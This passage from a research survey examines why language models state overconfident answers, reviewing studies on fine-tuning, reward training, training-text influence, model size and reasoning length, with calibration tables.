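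SFT's success here does not mean that the usual SFT stage protects calibration. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, with the true replies, so the model practised what the researchers then measured. Ordinary SFT data rarely includes such questions, and in Tülu 3, SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors.

Reward-based training can even make token probabilities more useful for choosing among a model's sampled answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B with SFT on a stronger model's solutions and another with reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. They then sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% with the most concentrated token probabilities. Restricting the vote to that 10% raised accuracy from 57.4%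 to 62.8% after reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% after SFT.

The order was reversed before the model had written anything. At that point, the concentration of its probabilities predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.526 after SFT and 0.320, worse than chance, after reinforcement learning. Two of the four tests come from a competition with few problems, so the exact figures may well be unstable, but the effect of reinforcement learning evidently depends on where in the answer the measurement is taken.

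### Stated confidence after the whole of tuning

Huang and colleagues followed token probabilities through all four stages of one model family, but nobody seems to have done the same for stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues, who traced the circuit that raises confidence in two tuned models, suggest comparing base, SFT and RLHF versions as a natural next step.

The closest available evidence comes from Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026). In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, they tested the base and tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the option each model rated most probable as its answer, then asked the model in a second prompt for the probability that this answer was correct.

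| Model and test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Stated confidence, base → tuned | ECE of stated confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| Mistral 7B, school science | 80% → 83% | 77% → 94% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
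| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60% → 60% | 85% → 92% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 57% → 69% | 48% → 92% | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school science | 81% → 82% | 50% → 60% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 72% → 72% | 60% → 69% | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 85% → 83% | 27% → 39% | 0.591 → 0.470 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, by 25 points on average, while accuracy rose by less than three points. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence still fell in six of the nine, because the base models had often been underconfident. Tuning can therefore raise stated confidence and also improve its calibration, if the questions are easy enough. The ECE of token probabilities, however, rose in all nine comparisons.

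The change was clearest in Llama. Tuning raised its mean confidence from between 47% and 49% on the three tests to between 90% and 92%. In both versions, mean confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the test, although accuracy ranged from 64% to 82% before tuning and still varied by 14 points afterwards. The result may depend on the prompt, however, as the tuned Qwen model stated only 39% confidence on the common-sense questions, where it got 83% right.

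A study by Tian and colleagues is often cited as evidence that stated confidence remains well calibrated after RLHF. They tested five assistants on three sets of questions, and in 12 of the 15 comparisons, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities. For example, GPT-4's ECE on trivia was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for token probabilities. All three exceptions involved Claude models, and the advantage was less consistent across measures for Llama 2 70B than for the GPT models.

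This comparison uses two measures taken after RLHF, so it can't show how RLHF changed either one. Tian and colleagues did not measure stated confidence in base models. If RLHF had pushed the token probabilities close to 100%, then on any test where the assistant was right about 90% of the time, stating 90% confidence in every answer would look well calibrated by comparison. The ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence was 0.024 on trivia, 0.201 on science questions and 0.350 on questions about common misconceptions, which is roughly what we would expect if its confidence had responded too little to difficulty.

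When a prompt required GPT-4 to give four guesses, each with a probability, its ECE fell to 0.056 on the science questions and 0.198 on the misconceptions. As with many of the other remedies, its stated confidence came down, but the researchers' measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones did not improve on either test.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, place more of the blame on how developers grade models than on raters. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Developers who select models and training methods by their scores on such tests will end up with models that guess,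 much as students answer every question on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Their proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs λ points, a guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should answer when it is more than 75% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule as a training reward and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no penalty for wrong answers, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

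The argument convincingly explains why models answer questions they should decline, but it explains less about the confidence they state. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong guess stated with 20% confidence gets the same score as one stated with 95%, so a model has no reason to lower or raise its confidence. A model that already tended to write "95" before this kind of training could keep doing so without lowering its score. The Llama 3 model in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, for example, stated about 94% confidence on average before it received any reward.

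## What models learn about confidence from their training text

The Llama 3 model that stated about 94% confidence before it received any reward must have learned to do so in pretraining or SFT. Both stages train a model to continue text the way the text's writers did. So models may state high confidence because the people and assistants they imitate write that way.

### Percentages and hedges in the text

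Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. The counts peaked at 50%, 95% and 100%, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five and ten. This fits models' tendency to state confidence in round numbers, with 95% and 100% among the most common. But models whose stated confidence clusters near the maximum almost never give 50%, even though it is also a peak in the text. The frequencies therefore explain models' use of round numbers better than they explain high confidence.

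Many of these percentages come from phrases like "100% organic", web-page code and 95% confidence intervals, and don't express how sure anyone is. The researchers set such cases aside and read 100 uses of "100%" in online question and answer posts. Writers negated it in 44 of them, and half of those 44 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 uses claimed complete certainty.

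People who answer questions online also hedge a good deal. In the part of the Pile taken from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers, about four times as often as "I'm sure" and "It must be", which appeared 104 times. In questions, the doubtful phrases appeared 222 times per million words and the certain ones 280 times. Some hedges are only politeness, but a model that copied the people writing these answers would not sound certain all the time.

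Models also seem to learn little from their training text about what confidence percentages mean. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 complete an answer that began "I'm 90% sure it's", it got 57% of the trivia questions right. Across their phrasings and question sets, the expected calibration error between the percentage in the prompt and the accuracy of the answers was 0.30 to 0.50. In 21 of 28 comparisons, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%".

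Instruction data seems a more likely source of confident language. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets for words that strengthen or weaken a claim. Strengthening words outnumbered weakening ones in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most of the words they found were neutral or ambiguous.

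A surplus of confident wording in a dataset is not a fault if the answers are right. Models can also become overconfident without such a surplus. Tülu 3 was the only one of the four datasets without one, yet the model trained on it made four times as many confident errors after SFT as before, although that count measured confidence by token probabilities rather than wording.

Ulmer and colleagues also compared how often expressions occur in several text collections with how often six commercial models use them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 if they agree on half. It was between 0.33 and 0.53 for words and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages, which means the rankings of percentages agreed on 53% to 74% of pairs. This is weak evidence of copying, because the researchers didn't know whether the models had trained on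 these collections, and a common word is likely to be common in any English text.

Their role-playing test is stronger evidence. The same models answered the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee talking to a boss or a citizen talking to a monarch. How they expressed confidence, and how well it matched their accuracy, changed greatly with the role. Similarly, Xu and colleagues had found that models state more confidence when told to answer as an expert, without getting more answers right. Models have evidently learned how different kinds of speakers express confidence.

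### Tracing a stated confidence to training examples

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find which training texts influence the confidence a model states. They mainly used the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Each model answered a question and then, in reply to a second prompt, gave the probability that its answer was right.

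For each question, the researchers ran two keyword searches through the training data. One found the ten texts most similar in wording to the question and answer, and the other found the ten most similar to the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They searched the pretraining data and the tuning data separately.

They then estimated how much each text had influenced the stated confidence. A gradient lists how the loss on a text would change if each of the network's parameters rose slightly. The influence score of a training text d is the cosine between two gradients:

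influence of d = cos(∇ℓ(d), ∇ℓ(question, answer, request, number))

Here ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. The score is high if learning from the training text and learning from the test conversation would push the parameters in similar directions. Finally, the researchers compared every text from the first search with every text from the second, which gives 100 pairs per question, and calculated

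ratio = (pairs where the text about the question scored higher) / (pairs where the text about confidence scored higher)

A ratio above 1 means text about the question usually scored higher. The table gives the ratios for five sets of questions, and the last column converts the combined ratio into a share of pairs.

| Model | Pretraining data | Tuning data | Both | Pairs won by text about the question |
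|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. But the differences between models are modest, and the result for OLMo2-13B reversed when the researchers averaged the scores of the ten texts from each search. Text about the question then had the higher average in that model too. Later training stages had no consistent effect. DPO or RLVR raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and in a Llama model but not in the two OLMo2 models.

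### Why gradient similarity is weak evidence of a cause

The score has a clear meaning for a single training step. If the model takes a small step of size η on text d, the loss on the test conversation changes by roughly

change in loss ≈ −η × ∇ℓ(d) · ∇ℓ(question, answer, request, number)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, one more training step on d would make the conversation more likely. We can't infer from this how the model would have responded if it had never seen d. If a thousand texts teach the same habit, each can have a high score even though removing any one of them would change nothing. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradients, so a text the model has already learned almost completely can score as high as one that would change it a lot.

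Shared vocabulary may also account for some of the scores. The researchers calculated gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the network. A text mainly affects the embeddings of tokens it contains, so texts that share many words have an advantage. Later layers also affect these gradients, so the score reflects more than word overlap, but the searches had already selected texts for overlapping words.

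The most serious doubt comes from a further check, in which the researchers left the stated number out of the test conversation. The combined ratios were 0.75, 1.17 and 1.41, almost the same as before. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio hardly depends on the stated number, so it can't explain why a model stated 95% instead of 60%.

A direct test would be to remove the texts about confidence, retrain the model and see whether its stated confidence changed. Xia and colleagues did not do this, and they note that scores of this kind sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly. Their study can suggest which texts to remove in such a test.

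### Continuing an expert's text

Models might also become overconfident without copying confident wording. A forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, argues that the cause is a difference between reading text and writing it.

Pretraining text comes from outside the model and often contains facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a physics professor writes that a certain method is the best in her field. A model that has never heard of the method should predict that the rest of the document will treat it as the best, and the claim is probably also true. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for treating earlier text as evidence.

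As a model writes an answer, it builds on text it has already written. If it invents the name of a method, the name adds no outside information, but the model may still treat it as something an informed author wrote. On this account, instruction tuning makes the problem worse because it trains the model to continue every request as an ideal expert would, and an expert who has just given an answer has good reason to stand by it.

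A simple case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a question has four possible answers, the model gives each a 25% probability, and the experts in its training text are right 95% of the time. When an expert in the text chooses B, the model should raise its probability for B to 95%. When the model picks B itself, the probability should stay at 25%. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it states 95%.

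If the experts' accuracy is e and the model's is k, then

overconfidence = e − k

As long as e is about the same on every question, the model behaves like the judge who always says 90%.

The basic idea appears in an earlier forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which points out that a person who demonstrates a task may know more than the model that imitates them. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives a formal version, in which a model trained to predict sequences mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. This error arises only when something hidden from the model, such as an expert's private knowledge, influenced the actions it learned from.

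The argument fits several results. It predicts that a model will be more confident in an answer when the answer appears as the assistant's own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. It also predicts higher confidence when the model is given the role of an expert. Because the habit begins in pretraining, the argument is also consistent with base models already stating poorly calibrated confidence percentages.

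This explanation fits LifeEval, the test about ages at death, less well. No expert could know to within a year when a stranger will die, so a model that imitated an expert's judgement would state low confidence at that margin and much higher confidence at a margin of 20 years. Claude Haiku 3 stated high confidence whatever the margin, which looks more like imitation of an expert's tone than of an expert's judgement.

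One reader of the post asked whether it would be enough to say that good writing rarely corrects itself. A model that learned only this would stick to its answers without using them as evidence of anything. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which began a sentence, detected that it had not yet worked out the fact it needed, and went back to do so. Generating text one token at a time therefore does not make the tendency unavoidable.

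The post also gives a practical cause. An annotator who knows the truth can write an expert answer, but to write "I don't know" in the right places, they also have to know what the model knows.

### Training on other models' answers

If the argument is right, the effect of SFT data on confidence depends on how much more its writer knows than the model being trained. Whether the writer is a person or another model should make no difference in itself.

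In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of training the base model LLaMA 7B on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, whose answers came from volunteers. They measured the calibration of token probabilities on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and multiple-choice questions.

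Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant. On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration worsened with further passes. LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, prevented most of the harm. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not significantly worsen calibration further, though it used LoRA and rankings by GPT-4 instead of people.

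These results show that SFT can harm calibration without preference training, but they don't support the distribution-shift argument in particular. Both datasets came from writers who probably knew more than LLaMA 7B. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since Alpaca was built from only 175 example tasks and its answers are much more alike. The damage from repeated passes also suggests ordinary overfitting. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) similarly reports that SFT raised the probabilities of many answers from one pass to the next while their quality often fell.

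*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models wrote fluent, confident and well-structured replies that human raters liked, but their facts were less reliable than ChatGPT's. They had learned ChatGPT's style without the knowledge behind it. The study did not test what confidence numbers the models would give.

In the opposite case, a model learns from its own answers, which contain nothing it doesn't know. The SFT that improved calibration so much in Xie and colleagues' experiment was partly of this kind, because the model trained on its own correct answers to mathematics and trivia questions. The improvement fits the argument, but the training also included practice in judging whether answers were correct, which may have contributed. The researchers compared the model's own answers with outside ones only for their effect on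 accuracy. On school mathematics, training on the dataset's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own raised it to 94.6%.

### Teaching answers the model doesn't know

SFT data can also contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of examples with such facts. Models learned these examples more slowly than examples that matched their existing knowledge. As models learned the new facts, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports other researchers' finding that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

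*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) argues that when a model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply tends to resemble the replies in its training data to other questions it couldn't answer. If those replies stated specific facts, the model tends to invent one, and if they were "I don't know", it tends to reply that it doesn't know.

This finding comes from changing the data, so it is much stronger evidence of a cause than gradient similarity is. The same rule may well apply to confidence. If the answers in the SFT data are as firm for unfamiliar questions as for familiar ones, nothing in that data trains the model to sound less sure when it is guessing. However, the experiment concerned the content of the replies, not stated probabilities.

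Models copy confidence numbers when the training data contains them. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini to state how often its sampled answers agreed with one another. That agreement rate was higher than the model's actual accuracy, and the model's stated confidence became too high in the same way. When the researchers corrected the targets to match actual accuracy before training, the overconfidence shrank. SFT can therefore raise or lower stated confidence, but ordinary instruction data may contain few such numbers to copy.

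### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict that a finished assistant will state high confidence. To tell them apart, researchers could start with one base model and prepare two sets of SFT data with the same questions and answers. One set would state every answer plainly, and the other would add a hedge or a low confidence score wherever the base model usually gets the question wrong. Researchers would then fine-tune models on each set, give half of the models preference training, and measure stated confidence in all of them.

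If training text is responsible, the models trained on plain answers should reach the ceiling after SFT alone, and the models trained on hedged answers should not. If preference training is responsible, all the models should state moderate confidence after SFT, and confidence should rise only in those that then receive preference training. A third set of answers, written by the base model in equally firm language, would test the distribution-shift argument. If only the wording matters, models trained on this set should state the same confidence as those trained on the plain answers.

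The SFT answers would have to come from people or from a base model, because many datasets contain the output of assistants that had already been through preference training. A model that learns to sound sure from ChatGPT's answers may be copying a habit that raters' preferences created, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The same may be true of the Llama 3 model with 94% confidence after SFT, if its training data included answers from such assistants.

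Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Huang and colleagues did roughly the reverse, keeping DPO the same and changing only the preference data. They measured confidence by token probabilities and found 1,630 confident errors with one dataset and 1,718 with another, about 5% more. Xie and colleagues also used token-based confidence, and they started with an already tuned model. Proskurina and colleagues did measure stated confidence, but only before and after the full tuning process.

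## Whether larger models and longer reasoning lower the ceiling

Most of the open models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many answered without reasoning first, so their high confidence might not persist in larger models or with longer reasoning. Reports that calibration improves with size are not enough to show this, because a model can become better calibrated without changing the confidence it states. If it always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises to 95%, its ECE falls to zero while its AUROC stays at 0.5.

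### Accuracy catching up with a fixed number

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and gave its confidence as a whole number. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests.

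The table shows two of the families on ARC-Challenge. Mean confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | Answers right | ECE | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83.4% | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 97.9% | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92.2% | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94.1% | 0.655 |
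| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 94.2% | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 95.0% | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 96.0% | 0.509 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose by 58 points and ECE fell by 47. None of that fall came from lower confidence, because mean confidence rose. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 83.4% in the smallest model and at least 89.5% in the largest. Gemma 3 shows even more clearly that ECE can fall without lower confidence. It stated about 95% confidence at every size, and its ECE fell to a tenth of what it had been while its AUROC stayed near chance.

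Discrimination improved somewhat in Qwen2.5. The 14B model made only about 100 mistakes on this test, so its AUROC of 0.655 could easily be off by 0.06. If the model's confidence falls below the ceiling only on wrong answers, that AUROC means it does so on about 31% of them. On TruthfulQA, the same model's accuracy was 13 points lower than on ARC-Challenge, but its mean confidence was only about three points lower.

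Shen also tried a reworded prompt on three of the models. Their median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

### Other tests of size

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 base and tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size across their measures of confidence, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated. ECE could have fallen because larger models were less sure of their mistakes or because they made fewer of them.

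*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* provides better evidence that size improves discrimination. It compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a difficult multiple-choice test, and both ECE and AUROC improved with size. The two smallest models did little better than chance, and the gains levelled off as size increased, so that the 8B model was already competitive with larger ones.

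However, when a second model judged confidence from the wording of the answers, the smaller models sometimes had a better AUROC. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to rate those replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so a failure unrelated to knowing their limits raised the small models' AUROC.

Other studies report smaller or less regular gains. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) found mild and often inconsistent improvements in models of up to 123 billion parameters, though it pooled stated confidence with many other measures. On questions about medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found no model family in which both calibration and discrimination improved steadily with size.

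Comparisons within one family above 30 billion parameters are rare, and most involve Llama:

- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to published statements, on a scale from 0 to 3. Llama 3 70B guessed 0.44 too high on average, while the 8B version had almost no bias. This measures confidence in other people's claims, which may differ from confidence in the model's own answers.
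- Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, found no consistent relation between size and calibration in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the models to sort sentences into categories, so their results say little about conversation.

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, so outside researchers can't extend these comparisons to them. Among the models they can compare, greater size alone has mostly raised accuracy, bringing it closer to confidence that was already high.

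### How working through a problem can expose doubt

Longer reasoning could help in a way that greater size does not, because the model can try a second approach in writing and draw on the result when it states its confidence. A model that answers immediately can base its confidence only on its internal state at that point.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, and tries two independent methods that are each right 60% of the time. If both methods fail, they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. The methods then agree in 40% of cases:

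both right: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

both wrong with the same answer: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04

When the two answers agree, the first is right 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the time. When they disagree, it is right only 0.24/0.60 = 40% of the time. If the model keeps its first answer and states 90% confidence when the answers agree and 40% when they disagree, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.75. Its accuracy is still 60%, so the whole gain comes from checking.

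The check must be independent of the first attempt. If the second attempt merely repeats the first, the two always agree, and a model that treats their agreement as confirmation might, for example, state 90% confidence every time and be right 60% of the time. Reasoning can therefore remove a ceiling or create one, depending on whether the later steps test the earlier ones.

In line with the hopeful case, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after solving a problem is generally better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, and better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The difference in calibration was typically smallest for factual recall, which takes little working out.

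### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same four 32B networks. It reports that the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is doubtful because the main results give the same figures for Qwen3's thinking mode and a different model, QwQ, on all six question sets, and one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

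Their additional tests don't have this problem. The table shows results on short factual questions, with each arrow running from the ordinary model to the reasoning model. In one version the models chose among ten phrases such as "almost certain", and in the other they stated a number. Qwen3 is the best-controlled case because the same network can run with its thinking mode off or on.

| Model pair | Answers right (numbers) | ECE, phrases | ECE, numbers | AUROC, phrases | AUROC, numbers |
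|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 52% → 48% | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.705 → 0.736 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 65% → 57% | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.672 → 0.719 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 53% → 45% | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.729 → 0.768 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 51% → 52% | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.600 → 0.710 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

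AUROC rose in all eight comparisons. ECE fell in three of four when the models used phrases, but in only one of four when they used numbers. Qwen3 was right about half the time with and without thinking. Thinking made its stated numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but if all its calibration error was overconfidence, their average was 89% without thinking and 90% with it. On TriviaQA, where the models got more answers right, the ECE of stated numbers fell in all four pairs.

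The spread of the ratings also changed. In the main experiment, models rated their confidence using ten categories, each a phrase with a probability range. The ordinary Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the top two. R1-Distill, which is Qwen2.5 trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, used more of the scale but rarely went below 55%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* likewise found that reasoning reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

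Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Size may therefore matter more for reasoning models than Shen's results for ordinary small models suggest.

### Text, training or accuracy

Higher accuracy can't explain the better discrimination in the table, because three of the four reasoning models got fewer answers right than their ordinary counterparts. The remaining possible explanations are the written reasoning and the training that taught the models to produce it.

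Yoon and colleagues stopped each model at eleven points in its reasoning, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In the reasoning models, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning grew longer, while accuracy changed little. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse. In one example, R1-Distill correctly named an Athenian reformer at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered another candidate and recovered when it ruled him out.

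They then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model rate its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA, with the ordinary Qwen2.5 for comparison.

| Reasoning available to the model | Answers right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the closing discussion of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
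| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |

Without its reasoning, R1-Distill did worse than the ordinary model on both measures, so the training alone had not improved its stated confidence. Cutting a reasoning model short also puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which may exaggerate the loss. Telling the model to discuss its confidence helped little. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking hurt calibration most, as we would expect if the benefit comes from checking.

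Without the hedging phrases, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, which made it more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The phrases seem to have lowered its confidence overall without adding information about which answers were wrong.

Ordinary models also improved, without further training, when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE improved less.

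*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports consistent results from models that wrote out no reasoning. It used P(True) to measure the models' confidence in their own answers. On TruthfulQA, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had an AUROC of 0.494, no better than chance, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.667. The two models come from different families, so this is only supporting evidence.

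The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the text, particularly the parts about the model's possible errors. Training matters because it makes the model write such text unprompted.

### When more reasoning strengthens a wrong answer

If the benefit comes from checking, longer reasoning may not add to it. Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" at the end of the reasoning to make the model continue, and found no reliable improvement.

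*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low, medium and high. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. Accuracy may have moved closer to the models' high confidence, as Shen found with larger models. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

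They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because every answer in this set is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, which rose by seven points in o3-mini and two in Claude.

A well-calibrated model could show the same rise. Suppose a model is right on 50 of 100 questions and states 50% confidence for each, then reasons for longer, gets 80 right and states 80% for each. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence in the 20 answers that are still wrong has risen by 30 percentage points. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of harm because confidence rose there without a matching gain in accuracy.

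Transcripts in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) suggest how this happens. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b first expressed doubt, then invented details that supported one another and became steadily more confident in a false answer. With longer reasoning, wrong final answers tended to appear earlier in the text and recur more often. The model had no new facts to check its first guess against, so its later steps mostly repeated it.

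Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this "hypothesis lock-in" and offer a proof that it raises confidence without changing accuracy. The proof assumes that the model never abandons its first guess, which is the point in question. Their experiment, with 47 trick questions and Llama 3.1 8B, is also inconclusive. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as reasoning grew longer, the opposite of the predicted drift. But they also report overconfidence above 25 points at every length, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

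The climate test by Lacombe and colleagues gives the most direct evidence against long reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for longer, it assigned higher confidence to the scientists' statements, and its accuracy did not improve beyond a modest length of reasoning. At its best setting it got 45% of the labels right, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does not reason before answering. With web search it got 88% right, but the reports print the label after each statement, so it may have found the answers by searching.

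What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly raised the average ECE on three difficult question sets, while asking the copy to look for flaws lowered it. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues found that people's calibration improved only when they wrote down a reason against their answer. Looking for flaws helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its own reasoning.

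## Training with feedback on stated confidence

Looking for flaws in an answer can make a person or a model doubt it, but learning how often similar answers have been wrong takes a record of past answers and their outcomes. Psychologists have tested what people learn from such records, and AI researchers now use them to train language models.

### What feedback did for people

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 two-option general-knowledge questions. After each session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes reviewing the volunteer's results with them, including a chart that compared stated confidence with the share of right answers. Calibration clearly improved, and almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The gains carried over modestly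 to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

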